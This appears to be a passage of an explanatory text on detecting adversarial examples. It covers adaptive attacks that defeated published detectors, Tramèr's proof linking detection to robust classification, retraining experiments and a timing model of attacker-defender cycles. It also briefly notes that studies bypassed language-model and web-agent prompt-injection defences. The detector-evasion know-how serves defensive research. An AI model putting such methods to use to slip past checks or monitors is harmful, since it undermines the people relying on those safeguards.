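Some detectors relied on a trace that attackers could avoid leaving. In the MNIST digits, the pixels around the edge are nearly always black, but the usual attacks lighten them slightly. One detector picked up this difference and worked well on digits. An attacker who knows this can leave the edge pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner also found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

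### The fate of a later detector

Two years later, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a test based on the scores a classifier gives to each class. When they added random noise to a perturbed image, the scores tended to move back towards the correct class, which did not happen with unaltered images. They reported that the test caught 99% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of unaltered ones.

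They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and computed perturbations that would hold up under noise. The test still caught 71% of these, with 4.5% false alarms.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, then tried a different attack, which made a perturbed image's scores mimic those of ordinary pictures of the target class. They also trained small neural networks to detect the mimicry, and attacked those too. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a 5% false-alarm rate.

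| Detector | Attack | Perturbed images caught | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Standard | 99.9% | 20 |
| Original test | Mimicry | 2.2% | 0.4 |
| Network trained on mimicry | Mimicry | 62.7% | 13 |
| Network trained on mimicry | New attack aimed at this network | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| Network retrained over 25 rounds | Mimicry | 83.1% | 17 |
| Network retrained over 25 rounds | New attack aimed at this network | 2.9% | 0.6 |

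In each of the 25 rounds, the researchers computed new attacks on the current detector and trained it on them. The detector became better at catching the mimicry attack but remained almost useless against an attack aimed at its latest version. A likelihood ratio below 1 means that an alarm is weak evidence that the image is unaltered.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) independently reduced the original test's detection rate to 0%. They got past all thirteen defences they examined, including this one. Nearly all the designers had tested their defences against adaptive attackers, but with attacks that were too weak, such as ones borrowed from work on other defences. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

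According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a proper adaptive attack comes after the designer has completely specified the defence. If the designer then changes the defence, the earlier attack no longer counts as a test of it.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Defences for language models have fared no better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed 12 of them and another that bypassed all eight it tested.

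### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector could be used to build a robust classifier. This suggests that detecting a perturbation is not much easier than working out what the original image showed.

The detector here is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it gives x the correct label and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr's new classifier handles an incoming image z as follows:

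1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, use its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed x into z, and z is within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z is also within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search is certain to find an accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other accepted image, w, but w can't be far from x. By the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

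distance(x, w) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so it labels w correctly. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every z within ε/2 of x.

A one-pixel image shows why the distance is halved. Let x have a brightness of 0.50 and let ε be 0.20. The detector gives the correct label, A, from 0.45 to 0.55. It rejects everything else from 0.30 to 0.70 and wrongly assigns label B above 0.70. If the attacker changes the pixel to 0.60, the detector rejects it, and the search covers 0.50 to 0.70, where the only accepted images have label A. If the attacker changes the pixel to 0.65, which is more than ε/2 from x, the search extends to 0.75 and may return B.

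Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. He worked out how robust a classifier each claim implied, then compared this with the best classifiers known. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that existed. The results for one detector implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the designers overestimated their detectors than that they made a breakthrough in classification without noticing, since most of them had tested only fixed attacks.

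Passing the check doesn't prove that a detector works. Adaptive attacks defeated the test by Roth and colleagues, even though it was one of the two that passed. It passed because its claims implied 66% accuracy, which is below the best classifier's 79%.

The theorem's search in step 2 is far too slow to run for a neural network, so the new classifier is only theoretical. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector even if no fast classifier is equally robust. Tramèr's argument that this would still be surprising relies on evidence that a lack of training data, rather than of computing power, limits robust classifiers.

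The proof works only for distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a sticker's size does not obey it. The proof also covers only detectors that must handle every image within ε, so it does not rule out a detector that only has to catch a fixed attack. A platform could still detect the specks and stickers that spammers add today, until spammers switch to other perturbations.

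### Does repeated retraining help?

Retraining can reduce successful attacks, but the benefit may shrink with each round. *NetGuise* (2026) describes a tool that disguises internet traffic so that a censor's classifier mislabels it. In the experiment, the censor retrained four times, each time on disguised traffic from the previous round, while the tool adapted too.

| Round of retraining | Fall in the evasion rate (percentage points) | Evasion rate afterwards |
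|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 10.4 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 43.5% |

Each fall in the evasion rate was a little over half the size of the previous one. If that continued, the rate would level off at about 39%. However, the censor trained only on disguised traffic from the latest round. Barth and colleagues' result suggests that a defender who also trained on older examples might do better.

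The variety of attackers in training also matters. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) simulates covert influence campaigns. The researchers trained four detectors, froze them, and trained new attackers against each one for 100 iterations. The attackers started from three kinds of behaviour, and the table shows each detector's result against the kind it handled worst.

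| How the detector was trained | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|
| On fixed attacks | 81% |
| Alongside one kind of adapting attacker | 64% |
| Alongside a varied group of attackers, in random order | 37% |
| With the researchers' full method | 23% |

The detector trained alongside one kind of attacker missed 31% of attacks from new attackers of that kind, but 64% of attacks from another kind. Even the best detector's miss rate rose by 6 to 8 percentage points after the new attackers trained against it.

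These results are much better than those of the detector that Hosseini and colleagues retrained 25 times. One likely reason is that their attacker could compute exactly how each change to the image affected the detector, while the simulated campaigns learned by trial and error and had limited time. The campaigns might have done better with more training.

Attackers and detectors that repeatedly adapt to each other don't always reach a stable state. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) simulates an eavesdropper and a detector on a link that uses quantum physics to share encryption keys. Over 20 rounds, the eavesdropper's ability to exploit the detector varied as much in the second half as in the first. The paper warns against certifying a detector because it holds off the current attacker, since the next attacker will train against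 that detector.

### How long does a detector stay useful?

None of these experiments measured how many days real attackers take to adapt, but a simple model shows why the delay matters. Suppose attackers need a days to find a new method after the defender blocks the old one, and the defender needs d days to start blocking the new method. If this cycle repeats, attacks get through for a share of the time equal to

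d / (a + d)

If the attackers' delay (a) is 21 days and the defender's delay (d) is 7 days, attacks get through 25% of the time. If automation cuts the attackers' delay to 7 days, that rises to 50%. If the defender instead cuts their own delay to 1 day, it falls to about 5%. The model assumes that attackers can always find another method, as they did in most of the image experiments.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows in theory that an operator who updates a classifier faster than people adapt to it can reverse the usual order, so that the people lead and the operator follows.

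Attackers may need many attempts to find a new method, and these attempts can expose them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests an automated attacker that sees only a security system's verdict and keeps trying new text until the system dismisses the attack as harmless. The paper notes that such probing is noisy, which gives the defender another signal. A detector that can't recognise a new perturbation might still flag twenty similar attempts from one account.

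Attackers who know about the retraining can also try to slow it down. Operators often ask analysts to label only inputs the detector is unsure about, as with the phishing detector's queue. *More Is Never Less* (2026) includes this problem in a test of malware detectors that the researchers retrain monthly, with test data from July 2022 to December 2024. In one setting, the attacker keeps altering a program until the detector labels it harmless with enough confidence not to send it to an analyst. If this kept the new method out of the training data for an extra two weeks, d would rise from 7 to 21 days. With a at 21, attacks would then get through half the time instead of a quarter of the time.
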